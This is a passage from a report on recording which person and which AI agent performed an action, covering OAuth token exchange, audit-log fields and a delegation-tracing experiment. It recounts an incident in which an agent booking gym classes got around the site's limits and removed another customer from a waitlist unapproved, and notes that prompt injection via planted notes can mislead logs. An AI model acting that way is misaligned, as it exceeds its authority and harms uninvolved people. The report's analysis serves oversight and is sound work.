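| The agent's own identity | `14:04 sent to customer-4471 by agent-07` | Yes | Yes | No |
| A delegated credential | `14:04 sent to customer-4471 by agent-07 for novak` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approval record and the register are needed to establish who approved the email and who is responsible for the agent, because none of these entries shows either fact.

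**The person's session.** Letting the agent use Novak's session is quick and has a security advantage. The customer database's existing rules about which records Novak may see apply to the agent from its first day, so it can't show Novak a record that Novak couldn't have opened. Older systems that recognise only human accounts also keep working without new integration.

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 20% of whom said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent took four to ten days of engineering. Another 7% said it took longer, and about a third didn't know. Baron suggests that when the work takes days, shared accounts and inherited permissions may become practical shortcuts. Having agents act under an employee's name may also encourage responsibility,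 since employees who know that an email will go out under their own name may check it more carefully. This argument is reasonable for one email that Novak reads before it goes, but much less so for sixty that an agent sends overnight.

The agent also inherits permissions it doesn't need. Novak can issue refunds, so an agent with Novak's session can too, even if its only job is to write about late deliveries. In Baron's survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require. Disabling the account to stop the agent also locks Novak out.

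If a company still has the agent's trace and can match it to the mail log, it can investigate whether the person or the agent acted. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) therefore goes too far in describing forensic investigation under impersonation as "nearly impossible". But the company should have been able to tell from the mail log alone, without depending on a second record.

**A shared service account.** Companies have used service accounts for decades to run backups, nightly reports and other jobs that no individual performs. The accounts keep working when an employee leaves, and an administrator can limit them to what the job needs. If exactly one agent uses an account and no person has its password, the account is in effect that agent's own identity.

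Problems start when a second agent needs similar access and someone reuses the account. After a year, four agents, an old script and an administrator who once made an urgent fix may all have used `svc-support`, so a log entry under that name could refer to any of them. The company also can't withdraw one agent's access without interrupting everything else that uses the account.

If an agent sends an email under its own identity, it is clear that software sent it and which software it was. Security staff can give the agent only the permissions it needs and suspend it without affecting anyone else. A separate identity is also the most accurate description of an agent that checks stock levels every night, since nobody asks for each check. Under the OAuth standard, neither delegation nor impersonation applies when a principal acts on its own behalf.

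When forty employees share one support agent, though, its identity doesn't show which of them made a request. Every email comes from `agent-07`, whether Novak or someone in another department asked for it. An employee who wants to misuse customer data could ask the agent to fetch it, and the database log would not include the employee's name.

The agent may also do things that its user isn't allowed to do. Suppose Novak can't see payment histories but the agent can, because the finance team uses it too. Novak asks for a summary of a customer's payments, the database checks the agent's permissions, and Novak gets the summary. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. If the agent had used Novak's session, the database would have blocked the request. Giving agents their own identities, instead of running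 them under employees' accounts, can therefore improve a company's logs but weaken its access control.

A **delegated credential**, which names both Novak and the agent, can avoid this, provided the database allows only actions that both are permitted to take. The agent can then read the records it needs for Novak, but not the payment histories. The log links each action to both of them, so an investigator can answer more questions than under any of the other arrangements.

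The drawback is that every system along the way has to read the credential and pass both names on. A mail server that can store only one name will drop the other. In the April draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards supply useful parts but no consistent way to represent the acting agent, so different systems record it differently.

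A delegated credential also doesn't prove that Novak asked for this particular email. Novak may have clicked "allow" in March to let the agent handle routine correspondence, and the email went out in June. *Authorization Architectures* explains that in a prompt injection, the attacker becomes the effective initiator while the agent uses the user's authority. If a planted note in the customer's file caused the disclosure, the log would still read "agent-07 for novak", which would describe the credential correctly but mislead readers about who wanted the account history sent.

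On balance, a delegated credential is best for tasks that a person starts, and the agent's own identity is best for scheduled work. Many agents do both kinds of work and need to switch credentials to match. If an old system accepts only a human or shared account, a gateway in front of it can record the agent, the person and the task number before passing the call on.

### What the surveys measured

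In Baron's survey, 52% of organisations said their agents used the identity of an application or workload (a running piece of software), and 36% said they gave each agent a dedicated identity. Together with the figures for shared accounts and human identities already mentioned, the answers add up to well over 100% because many organisations use several arrangements at once. An investigator may therefore have to find out how an agent was identified before interpreting its log entries.

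In the same survey, 32% of respondents said they could tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The 68% of organisations reported as unable to clearly tell the two apart are all the rest, including any that can usually tell but have some doubt. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), dropped the word "very" from its headline, which makes the finding sound more dramatic than it is.

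In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its "underlying context or initiator", although 44% agreed only somewhat. This result looks much better than the previous one, but both can be true, because an analyst who can't tell from the mail log whether Novak or an agent sent an email may still find the task in another system. The phrase "context or initiator" could also cover finding the task without finding the person.

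A separate survey produced the second common figure, that 28% of organisations can trace agents' actions everywhere. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran it online in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses from IT and security professionals. The accounts of what it measured differ:

| Account | What 28% could do |
|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system across all environments" |
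| Strata Identity | Reliably trace them to a "human sponsor" across all environments |

A company that can trace an email to its scheduling software, but not to the employee who set the schedule, meets only the first description. Strata Identity, which paid for the survey, uses the narrower wording, and *Authorization Architectures* repeats it. If some respondents were thinking only of systems, fewer than 28% can trace every action to a person.

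The 28% figure can also make traceability look worse than it is. *Authorization Architectures* reasons that, if the survey is representative, about three quarters of deployments lack the accountability that access controls depend on. But *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* reports that another 46% could trace actions in some environments, which brings the share with at least partial traceability to 74%. Partial traceability may be enough for an incident that stays inside one well-run system, but may not help with one that passes through a system where actions can't be traced.

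Both sponsors sell products for managing agents' identities, and both helped to write the questions. Respondents also judged their own organisations, which is less reliable than a test. A company can test itself better by having an employee and an agent each send ten similar emails, then asking an analyst to work out from the twenty log entries which of them sent each one. The surveys support the conclusion that few security professionals are fully confident in their records, but they can't establish how often real investigations fail because the records don't show who acted. They also can't show a trend, because their questions differed.

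### Three cases that a name does not settle

**The owner has left.** Suppose Novak set up an agent to email customers every morning about late deliveries, then left the company in May. In July, one of the emails discloses something it shouldn't. In one sense Novak started the task, but Novak didn't ask for the July email and could no longer have stopped it.

If the agent used Novak's account, closing that account would have stopped the emails. That is safe but awkward, and it gives someone a reason to keep the account open "for the automation". If the account stayed open, the log would show a former employee writing to customers. If the agent had its own identity, it would keep working as normal while the register still listed Novak as its owner.

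Under Besanson's rule, Novak's departure removes Novak's permissions from the shared list, leaving it empty, so the system refuses to run the task. This is the right default for an agent that can email customers, but a sudden stop could do harm if the agent sends safety notices. Before Novak's last day, the company should find the agent, give it a new owner and record the date of the change, leaving the old entries as they are. That requires knowing which agents exist, and only 21% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's 2025 survey kept a real-time register. *Authorization Architectures* also recommends treating a retired agent differently from a deleted one, so that records of its actions survive.

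Suppose an agent prepares fifty emails, and Lee selects them all and clicks "approve". One of them contains another customer's address. Lee authorised that email in the sense that it could not have gone out without the click, but Lee didn't write it and quite possibly never read it.

If the log records "approved by Lee" fifty times, Lee appears to have made fifty separate decisions. Each entry should refer to the same approval and record the batch size and which emails Lee opened. An investigator could then see that Lee approved fifty emails in four seconds after opening two. Besanson lists "rubber-stamping" under heavy load as a typical failure of human review, and these records would help a company catch it before a customer notices.

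Approving emails in a batch can be reasonable. If all fifty use one fixed template and differ only in the delivery date, Lee can check just the template and the list of dates. Lee has then authorised a rule, and the log should record that rule. An email that departs from the template is outside what Lee approved, even if it was in the batch.

**A person follows an agent's bad advice.** Novak asks an agent how to deal with a customer's complaint. The agent recommends sending the full account history, and Novak copies the agent's text into an email and sends it. As noted earlier, the log correctly records the employee's name but not the AI tool's influence. None of the four arrangements closes this gap, because the agent never presents a credential to the mail server.

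The only evidence of the agent's part in the planning is likely to be the conversation in the agent's own records. A company could make it easier to connect the agent's recommendations to employees' actions by numbering each one and having its customer service software save the number when an employee accepts the recommendation. The number won't be saved if the employee retypes the advice or reads it on a personal phone.

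The record of the conversation can also count against the employee. If Novak says that the agent recommended the disclosure, the record may show that it recommended sending only the delivery date. Without the record, the company must either believe Novak or risk ignoring a fault in the agent, which may be giving the same advice to everyone else.

### The gym booking, and who is to blame

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported on an Australian man, identified only as Andrew, who had asked his AI assistant to book gym classes. He used OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude service. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found a way around the gym's limits and booked classes months in advance. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. As Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains, the booking system had no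 safeguard against one user cancelling another's reservation. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third, and it couldn't put that person back.

The public evidence comes mainly from Andrew and his exchanges with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age notes that this led many readers to doubt the story. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) took the report seriously enough to issue advice the next day. It described the removal as something Andrew "didn't explicitly approve".

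Separating the roles makes the incident easier to describe. Andrew asked for a better place on the waitlist. The agent chose to remove someone and did so. Nobody authorised the removal. Andrew hadn't approved it, and the booking system accepted the request without checking whether he had the right to make it.

None of these accounts reports whose credential the agent used. If it used Andrew's login, the gym's log would probably show Andrew cancelling a stranger's place, and the staff could reasonably conclude that he had cheated. A delegated credential would have pointed them to the agent, but it would not have protected the other customer, because the system didn't check permissions for cancellations.

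Later, Andrew asked the agent to draft an email warning the software provider about the flaw. Paganini (2026), in *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack*, reports that Andrew reviewed the draft and told the agent to send it. Andrew and the agent were involved in both the removal and the email, but Andrew saw and approved only the email. A log with a single "user" field would make both look like his own actions.

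Knowing who did what doesn't settle who is to blame. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* quotes the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney: "Software is not a legal person." Even if an investigation finds that the agent chose the action, any legal liability must fall on a person or a company. Delaney says this could be the user, the designer of the agent's software, the developer of the model or the operator of the vulnerable system, but he calls the question an unknown area of Australian law.

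Companies also differ on who is responsible internally when an agent does something unintended. Baron found that 28% of organisations usually hold the security or IT team responsible, 25% the developers and 18% the business or product owner. Only 6% hold the person who started the task responsible, and 15% were unsure. If an agent works under an employee's account, its mistakes therefore appear in the log under the name of someone few companies would hold responsible.

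Intent is harder to establish than attribution or blame. The gym agent described the removal as a test and later apologised for not using a dry run, according to The Next Web. These messages, like a model's stated reasoning, are poor evidence of why it acted.

Evidence about the person's intent is usually better. Asking to move up a waitlist doesn't show that Andrew wanted anyone removed. It would be different if he had written "do whatever it takes", or had seen the plan and let it continue. If he had learned about the first removal and then asked for another, the second request would be strong evidence of intent. The log should therefore keep the original wording of each request and a record of what the person had seen by then. It should also have separate fields for who asked, who approved and which agent acted, but none for who was "responsible", because any value the software entered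 there would be a guess made before an investigation.

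## Credentials that name both the person and the agent

A mail server can record Novak and the agent in separate fields only if it receives both names in a form it can check. The agent could add "on behalf of Novak" to its request, but so could any other program. A delegated credential avoids this problem because a separate system signs both names, and the mail server accepts that system's signature.

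### What an access token contains

In OAuth, that separate system is the authorization server, often a company's login service. It checks who is asking, decides what to allow and issues an access token, a short piece of data that the agent attaches to each request. It can limit the token to one system and a few kinds of action, and set it to expire after a few minutes.

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT has a header, a set of claims (named values, such as an expiry time) and a signature. Anyone who holds the token can usually read its claims, but changing one invalidates the signature, which the mail server can detect with the authorization server's public key. Other access tokens are random strings, and the mail server has to query the authorization server to find out what they stand for.

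An ordinary token issued to Novak names only Novak, in its `sub` claim (short for "subject").

### How token exchange adds the agent

The IETF, the main standards body for the internet, published its token exchange standard in 2020. It lets a program trade one token for another that suits a particular purpose. For the email about the late delivery, the exchange would work as follows:

1. Novak logs in, and the agent's software receives a token with Novak as its subject. This is the subject token, which identifies the person the agent is working for.
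2. The agent, agent-07, obtains a token of its own. This is the actor token.
3. The agent's software sends both tokens to the authorization server, names the mail server as the target and asks for permission to send mail.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether agent-07 may act for Novak.
5. It returns a new token, the issued token, which the agent presents to the mail server.

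In the fourth step, the authorization server can check the subject token for a `may_act` claim. If this claim names agent-07, the agent is eligible to act for Novak. The claim doesn't show that the agent ever did so, so the log field for the acting agent should not be filled from it.

Decoded, the issued token might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
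  "sub": "novak",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-07" },
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp": 1781100480,
  "jti": "tok-5521"
}
```

The company's login service issued this token (`iss`) for use at the mail server (`aud`). Novak is the subject, and the `act` claim names agent-07 as the actor. The token permits only sending mail and expires at 14:08 on 10 June 2026, which the `exp` claim gives in seconds since 1970. The `jti` claim is the token's identifier.

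From this token and the request, the mail server should write an entry like this:

```
2026-06-10T14:04:12.318Z action=mail.send result=success
  to=customer-4471 actor=agent-07 on_behalf_of=novak
  token_id=tok-5521 task=T-318
```

The task number has to be sent with the request, because the standard doesn't put one in the token. An investigator can use the token's identifier to find the authorization server's record of the exchange, if the server keeps one.

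A product that supports token exchange can still produce tokens that name only Novak. If the agent's software sends a subject token but no actor token, the result is impersonation. Even when it sends both, the authorization server may, depending on its configuration, issue a token without an `act` claim. A company should therefore decode a real token before go-live and check that it contains the claim.

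The exchange also leaves the subject token valid, so the agent's software still holds a token that names only Novak. Any system that accepts it will log Novak alone. In the IETF's delegation example, the subject token is meant only for the authorization server. A company that copies this restriction prevents the agent from using the token elsewhere.

An agent's name is only as reliable as the check behind it, so a name like "agent-07" is poor evidence if anyone could have registered it. In a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards group, South treats authenticating the agent's software as a separate problem from authenticating the person and recording what that person delegated. South also warns that dynamic client registration, which lets any program register with a server and receive credentials, creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

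### When one agent calls another

Suppose agent-07 plans the email but a second agent, agent-12, sends it. When agent-07 calls agent-12, it passes along a token that names Novak and agent-07. Agent-12 exchanges this for a token that the mail server will accept, using the token it received as the subject token and its own as the actor token. The authorization server places the earlier actor inside the new one:

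```json
{
  "sub": "novak",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-12",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-07" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` claim names the current actor, and the innermost names the earliest. To follow the task in order, an investigator starts with Novak, then reads the `act` claims from the innermost outward. The mail server's log entry should now have `actor=agent-12` and an extra field, `via=agent-07`.

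Under the standard, the mail server must base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". McGuinness gives a security reason to rely on them less. Nobody re-signs the earlier entries at each step, so the whole chain's integrity depends on the final token's signature. The mail server can verify that the last authorization server included agent-07, but it has no independent proof that agent-07 took part.

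This is a small weakness if one company's authorization server handled both exchanges, since it authenticated both agents. It matters more if agent-12 belongs to an outside mailing service with its own authorization server. That server could leave out agent-07 or insert the wrong name, and its signature would still be valid. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain. Even if a token lists no earlier actor, there may have been one. An investigator should treat the names that do appear as leads and check them against each authorization server's records.

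Besanson's design limits a chain to the permissions that everyone in it shares, but under the IETF standard's rule about earlier actors, a mail server has to ignore agent-07 when it decides whether to allow a request. The authorization server therefore has to apply the limit when it issues agent-12's token.

### What newer proposals would add

Several people have published Internet-Drafts to fill these gaps. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The drafts below are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed.

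**The OAuth Actor Profile** makes the `act` claim more precise. It requires the claim to include the issuer of the agent's name, because two companies may each have an "agent-07". It also recommends a label, `sub_profile`, with values such as `user`, `service` and `ai_agent`, because an `act` claim alone doesn't show that an AI agent was involved. In the IETF's examples, the actor is `admin@example.com`, which could well be a human administrator acting for a user.

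The label is optional, however. McGuinness advises issuers to omit it when the recipient doesn't need it for access decisions or auditing, because it can reveal how a person works. An actor without a label is unclassified, so a log should not record it as human.

Many companies currently use the `client_id` claim, which identifies the application that requested the token, to work out which agent acted. McGuinness objects that one registered application may run many agents. During a changeover, a company can issue tokens with both claims and record any cases where they conflict. The profile also requires each system to set a maximum chain length and reject longer chains, because shortening them would silently remove actors from the record.

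**Actor Receipts** address the weak evidence for earlier actors. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that each authorization server that adds an actor also sign a small receipt for that step. Each new receipt contains a hash of the previous one, much like the hash chain in a protected log. For the email, the older receipt would cover agent-07 acting for Novak, and the newer one would cover agent-12. The mailing service's authorization server couldn't change agent-07's receipt without invalidating the original signature.

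The receipts may cover only part of the chain, and that part must begin with the most recent actor. Any missing receipts are therefore for the steps closest to Novak, which an investigator often needs most. Issuers can add a signed claim that coverage is complete, which lets a recipient detect a missing receipt. But even a complete set doesn't show that the permissions in the final token were in force when the earlier steps took place. In a companion draft, McGuinness proposes that each actor sign for its own part in the chain.

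**The on-behalf-of draft**, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), proposes that an application name the agent when it asks for Novak's consent. In a token exchange, by contrast, Novak may never learn which agent received permission, because the exchange takes place between programs. Under the draft, the agent later presents its own token, and the authorization server checks that the token belongs to the agent Novak approved, according to a walkthrough by WorkOS, which sells login software. The consent record and the issued token would then name the same agent.

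**The audit architecture** covers the logs themselves. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose four types of record, which share a trace identifier and refer back to earlier events. For the email, they might contain the following:

| Record type | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Novak asks for an email about the late delivery |
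| Delegation | Agent-07 gives agent-12 permission to send mail until 14:30 |
| Authorization transition | Lee's approval changes what the agents may send |
| Action | Agent-12 sends the email for Novak |

The authorization transition record is the most unusual of these. An investigator could replay such records in sequence to work out which permissions were in force at 14:04, even if somebody changed them at 14:10.

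Kühlewind and Birkholz don't assume that the agent is trustworthy. Tools and services are supposed to record each request as they received it, without relying on the agent's description of it. Their design can't help if a service refuses to keep records or if the operators of all the systems collude.

The draft's sample records also show why common formats need careful checking. According to the text, the user is the subject of any token issued for a run, but the sample token has the agent in its `sub` (subject) claim and the user only in a separate list. Software that relied on `sub` to identify the person would record the agent instead. The list also runs from the user to the latest agent, whereas nested `act` claims run from the latest actor to the earliest. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names and formats in these samples as placeholders, so a company should not build its logs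 around them yet.

The table shows where each document stood in early December 2026.

| Document | Date of version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, IETF | January 2020 | Published standard |
| On-behalf-of draft, Senarath and Dissanayaka | August 2025 | Expired in February 2026 |
| Actor Profile, McGuinness | 30 April 2026 | Past its expiry date of 1 November, unless renewed |
| Actor Receipts, McGuinness | April 2026 | Past its expiry date of 29 October, unless renewed |
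| Verifiable actor chains, Prasad and colleagues | 15 June 2026 | Due to expire on 17 December |
| Audit architecture, Kühlewind and Birkholz | 7 September 2026 | Active until 11 March 2027 |

Progress towards a standard for auditing agents has been slow. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on the subject in May 2026, but the request was declined on 6 July. For now, a company can rely on the `act` claim as a published standard and should treat anything beyond it as subject to change. If a vendor advertises support for one of the drafts, the company should ask which version.

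### What Datadog and GitHub record

A platform that runs its own agents can record the names of both the person and the agent in its audit log without waiting for these drafts. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and GitHub, which hosts software projects, document fields for this purpose.

In Datadog's Audit Trail, the `@evt.actor` field normally identifies whoever performed an action. When an agent acts for a user, Datadog puts the agent in that field and moves the user to `@delegator.actor`. GitHub's documentation describes a `user` field for the person who initiated the agent's action and an `agent_session_id` for the session that produced it. GitHub also sets a flag to true on every agent event.

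| What an investigator wants to know | Datadog | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Did an agent act? | `@evt.actor.mode` is present | The agent flag is true |
| Which agent or session? | `@evt.actor` | `agent_session_id` |
| For whom? | `@delegator.actor` | `user` |

These differences can easily mislead someone who searches both logs. Searching Datadog's main actor field for Novak would miss everything agents did for Novak, because those entries have Novak's name in the other field. Searching the `user` field in GitHub's log for Novak would find agents' actions, and an analyst who overlooked the flag might take them for Novak's own. A company that sends both logs to a SIEM should map them to the same two fields, one for the actor and one for the person.

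Both logs have gaps. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* says that attribution varies by agent and by type of action. Datadog hasn't added attribution to all its agents yet, so a search for ag 

actions misses those by agents that lack it, and an empty result doesn't show that no agent acted. Datadog's managed agent features are also unavailable in GovCloud, its environment for government customers.

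Datadog has a separate field, `is_mcp_call`, for actions that arrive through its Model Context Protocol server. The field can show that a request came through a route built for AI tools, but it doesn't identify the agent on its own. GitHub's session identifier appears only when an event results from an agent session, so some events that carry the agent flag may lack it.

Neither log covers what the same agent did elsewhere, so an investigator still needs a shared task number to connect entries from several platforms.

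### Where these credentials fail

Delegated credentials solve much of the attribution problem when an agent calls a company's own systems through their APIs. South reports that existing OAuth frameworks work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and the user waits for the result. They may fall short when an agent crosses into other organisations, works long after the request or serves several people at once.

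The simplest failure occurs when a receiving system ignores the `act` claim. A mail server might verify the signature, read `sub`, find that Novak may send mail and log the email under Novak's name. The token is correct, but the log looks the same as it would under impersonation. A system that checks only Novak's permissions may also let a malicious agent do anything Novak can do within the token's limits.

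McGuinness recommends that receiving systems check whether the agent may act for that particular person. A system can also refuse requests that lack an `act` claim wherever it expects an agent. Otherwise an agent could avoid attribution by presenting an older kind of token. If the company can't change the mail server, a gateway can make these checks instead. The authorization server's records provide a backup, but they show only that the agent obtained a token, not whether or how often the agent used it.

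**Stolen tokens** produce false log entries that look valid. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so a thief who copies one from a badly protected log can send an email that the mail server records as "agent-07 for novak". The best protection is to tie the token to a secret key that the agent holds. The token then includes a `cnf` claim that identifies the key, and the agent must prove it has the key when it makes a request, which a thief with only the token can't do.

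This protection doesn't help if the attacker controls the agent's machine, because the attacker can then use the key too. It also doesn't stop prompt injection, because the real agent has the key. Narrow permissions and short token lifetimes limit the harm in both cases. Short lifetimes also matter because tokens already issued can keep working after a person withdraws the agent's permission. The authorization server should also authenticate every program that requests a token exchange. The IETF warns that without this check, someone with one stolen token may be able to exchange it for others.

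**Browser agents** can act without credentials that name both the person and the agent. If an agent controls Novak's browser, opens the company's webmail and clicks "send", the browser attaches Novak's session cookie, as it would if Novak had clicked. No program requests a token exchange, so the mail server has no `act` claim to record. South warns that such agents bypass all the traditional controls on programming interfaces.

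If a system has a programming interface, the company can require agents to use it and block them from the web version. If it doesn't, the company can give the agent a separate browser profile and its own account, and have the agent's software record the task and the person. South also calls for robust authentication of web agents, which would let a website distinguish an agent from its user. Websites would have to check for this authentication, and an agent that didn't identify itself could still look like Novak.

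Local agents cause a similar problem on an employee's computer. If Novak starts a coding assistant on a laptop, the operating system normally runs it under Novak's account. The assistant may be able to read Novak's files and use any command-line program Novak is already logged in to. A file server or code repository would then receive the same credentials from the assistant as from Novak.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want local tools, including the file system and the command line, to check the agent's authorisation and keep records tied to the agent's own credential. Ordinary operating systems instead base a program's permissions mainly on the account that runs it. A practical substitute is to run the agent under a separate account or in a virtual machine, with its own credentials and without Novak's saved logins. This makes the agent less convenient, because somebody has to choose which files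 to share with it. The separation fails if Novak copies a personal access token into the agent's workspace to save time.

South notes that OAuth was designed for authorisation by individual users and that no popular protocol supports **shared agents**, which work for a group. If Novak asks for an email in a team chat and Lee adds "include the account history", a token with one subject can name only one of them. The agent should use a separate token for each person's request and should not combine their permissions. When two people have shaped one action, the log entry should point to the messages from both.

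A company can find many of these failures by listing every route through which an agent can reach a system, including the browser and the command line. It can then have the agent perform one harmless action by each route and check whether the receiving system's log contains both names. The company needs to close any route that records only Novak or move it behind a gateway. If it can do neither, investigators will have to use other evidence to work out who acted.

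## Working out who acted when the records do not say

Suppose agent-07 works for both Novak and Lee under its own identity, and a confidential price appears in a Slack channel that most of the company can read. The log records that agent-07 posted it and took five other actions in the same few minutes, but not whom it was working for. An investigator must first group the six actions by task. That would show who set the task behind the post and what else the agent read for it.

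### Why the same records can fit several answers

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs and traces aren't always enough to settle this. They treat each grant of authority to an agent as a separate delegation, so Novak's task and Lee's task count as two. In their example, one agent takes six actions under two delegations that overlap in time. The table adds names to this example. Drive stores files, and Confluence holds a company's internal web pages.

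| Action | Trace | If each trace is one task | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a Drive file | A | Novak | Novak |
| 2. Read a Slack channel | B | Lee | Novak |
| 3. Read a second Drive file | A | Novak | Lee |
| 4. Read a Confluence page | B | Lee | Lee |
| 5. Post in Slack | B | Lee | Novak |
| 6. Write a Drive file | A | Novak | Lee |

Suppose the price came from the first Drive file. The same log entries then fit two accounts. If each trace is one task, the agent read the price for Novak and then leaked it while working for Lee. In the other grouping, the file and the post were both part of Novak's task, and Lee was not involved.

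Mishra and Sharad's printed example contains a small error. They compare grouping by trace with grouping by tool, but the Drive actions on their list are exactly the actions in trace A, so the two groupings are the same. The last column of the table gives a different grouping.

Their general proof doesn't depend on the example. Let E be the set of actions, R the links between them that traces record, and A the details of each action, such as the tool and the time. Let D be the true assignment of actions to delegations. Ordinary records contain the first three but not the fourth, so they behave like the output of a function that drops D:

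F(E, R, A, D) = (E, R, A)

If a different assignment, D′, replaces D and nothing else changes, the output is still (E, R, A), so nobody can work out the assignment from the records. When six actions are divided between two delegations, with at least one action in each, 2⁶ − 2 = 62 assignments fit the same records.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that no recorded detail reveals the delegation. If Lee's task had used a token naming Lee, the log would separate the two tasks. The proof also treats all 62 assignments alike, but an investigator may know that Lee was asking about returned goods that morning and had no use for a price list. Such evidence can strongly favor one answer without proving it.

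Better credentials solve only part of the problem, because even a token whose nested `act` claims list every agent in the chain doesn't identify the task. Investigators can't use it to distinguish between two tasks that Novak gave to the same agent.

Traces don't solve this either, because they record which action caused which, and authority can pass along a different path. An agent may run several searches at once and retry one an hour later, which leaves several unconnected traces for a single task. A single trace can also contain actions taken under two delegations if one agent hands part of the work to another with narrower permissions.

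### Giving each delegation an identifier

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is to record the delegation when the agent acts. A gateway creates an identifier for each delegation, ties it to the person who logged in and attaches it to every tool call. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's delegation gets its own identifier and a link to its parent. The gateway's log might then contain these entries:

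```
delegation=D-41 parent=none person=novak agent=agent-07 read  drive/prices
delegation=D-42 parent=D-41 person=novak agent=agent-12 share slack/sales
delegation=D-43 parent=none person=lee   agent=agent-07 read  confluence/returns
```

A search for D-41 and everything descended from it finds the first two entries and leaves out Lee's, even if no trace connects them.

A session number is simpler, and many systems already have one. But an agent that retries a task may open a new session each time, and sub-agents on other machines open their own. An investigator would then have several session numbers for one task and no parent links to join them.

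If the gateway accepted whatever identifier the agent sent, a compromised agent could record its own actions under Lee's delegation. Mishra and Sharad therefore have the gateway create or check the identifier, and treat labels from the agent as unverified hints. When the gateway can't match a call to a delegation, it should record "unknown" instead of leaving the field blank.

A company that copies this design should make the parent link mandatory. It is optional in Mishra and Sharad's minimal list of fields, but nobody can follow sub-agents without it. The gateway must also be able to match each call to its task. If agent-07 sends calls for Novak and Lee through one connection, the gateway may have to rely on the agent's own label. A separate session or short-lived token for each task would avoid this.

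People can still get around the system. An employee who wants to hide a leak could have an agent read ten documents under ten separate delegations and share them under an eleventh, so no single delegation looks suspicious. Searching the records by person would show all eleven together, but no search would find an action that never passed through the gateway.

Like a delegated credential, the identifier shows nothing about intent, so a post caused by a planted note would still appear under Novak's delegation.

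### What the experiment measured

Mishra and Sharad simulated a company with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents and ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent searched several tools in parallel and combined the results. In the second, several agents shared a task. The third involved repeated failures and retries. They gave only 60% to 80% of the recorded actions a trace identifier, to resemble a real company's uneven records.

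They compared three ways of grouping the actions without delegation identifiers. The first used only traces, or session numbers where traces were missing. The second grouped actions that were close together in time. The third, a hybrid, merged traces and sessions by time, user, agent and tool, much as security teams do now.

Recall is the share of a delegation's actions that a method put in the right group. The number in brackets in the table is the 5th percentile of recall, meaning only 5% of delegations scored lower. Ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the records, so 1 is best.

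| Workflow | Measure (median) | Traces only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel searches | Recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| | Ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Several agents | Recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| | Ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Repeated attempts | Recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |
| | Ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its prose assigns the 10,856 to the traces-only method and the 0.79 to the hybrid.

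Neither measure means much alone. For parallel searches, traces gave a single answer that typically contained 6% of the delegation's actions, because the typical delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces. An investigator could easily trust this answer, since nothing in the records would suggest a second one. The hybrid method found every action, but recall doesn't fall when a group also includes other people's actions, so putting the whole day's log in one group would also give a recall of 1. Mishra and Sharad don't report what share of the actions in each group belonged there.

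The workflow with several agents was easier than it sounds because each delegation in it happened to produce one connected trace. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about teams of agents whose traces split into disconnected pieces.

Delegation identifiers scored a perfect 1 on both measures by construction, because the gateway recorded who acted when each action took place and the test then read that record back. The score covers only actions that passed through the gateway, and the simulation sent only 80% of calls through it. The experiment is useful for measuring how badly the older methods do under conditions that Mishra and Sharad chose to be hard for those methods.

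A separate test measured the overhead in a small system that made real tool calls and produced about 70,000 events. The extra fields added 247 bytes to a 341-byte event, an increase of 72%. At the 95th percentile, the gateway took 0.29 milliseconds longer per call.

The added storage depends on how busy the agents are. At the low end of the simulated volumes, 200,000 delegations a day with 20 events each produce 4 million events, and the extra fields take up about 1 GB a day. At the high end, 2 million delegations a day with 500 events each produce a billion events, and the extra fields take up 247 GB a day, or about 90 TB a year before compression. The high end assumes 200 delegations per user a day, so most companies of this size should expect to be much nearer the low end.

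Searching also became simpler. By Mishra and Sharad's own count, writing a typical query takes 6 to 14 steps without the identifier and 1 to 3 with it. Both work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-search software.

### Speed, retries and the programs behind an action

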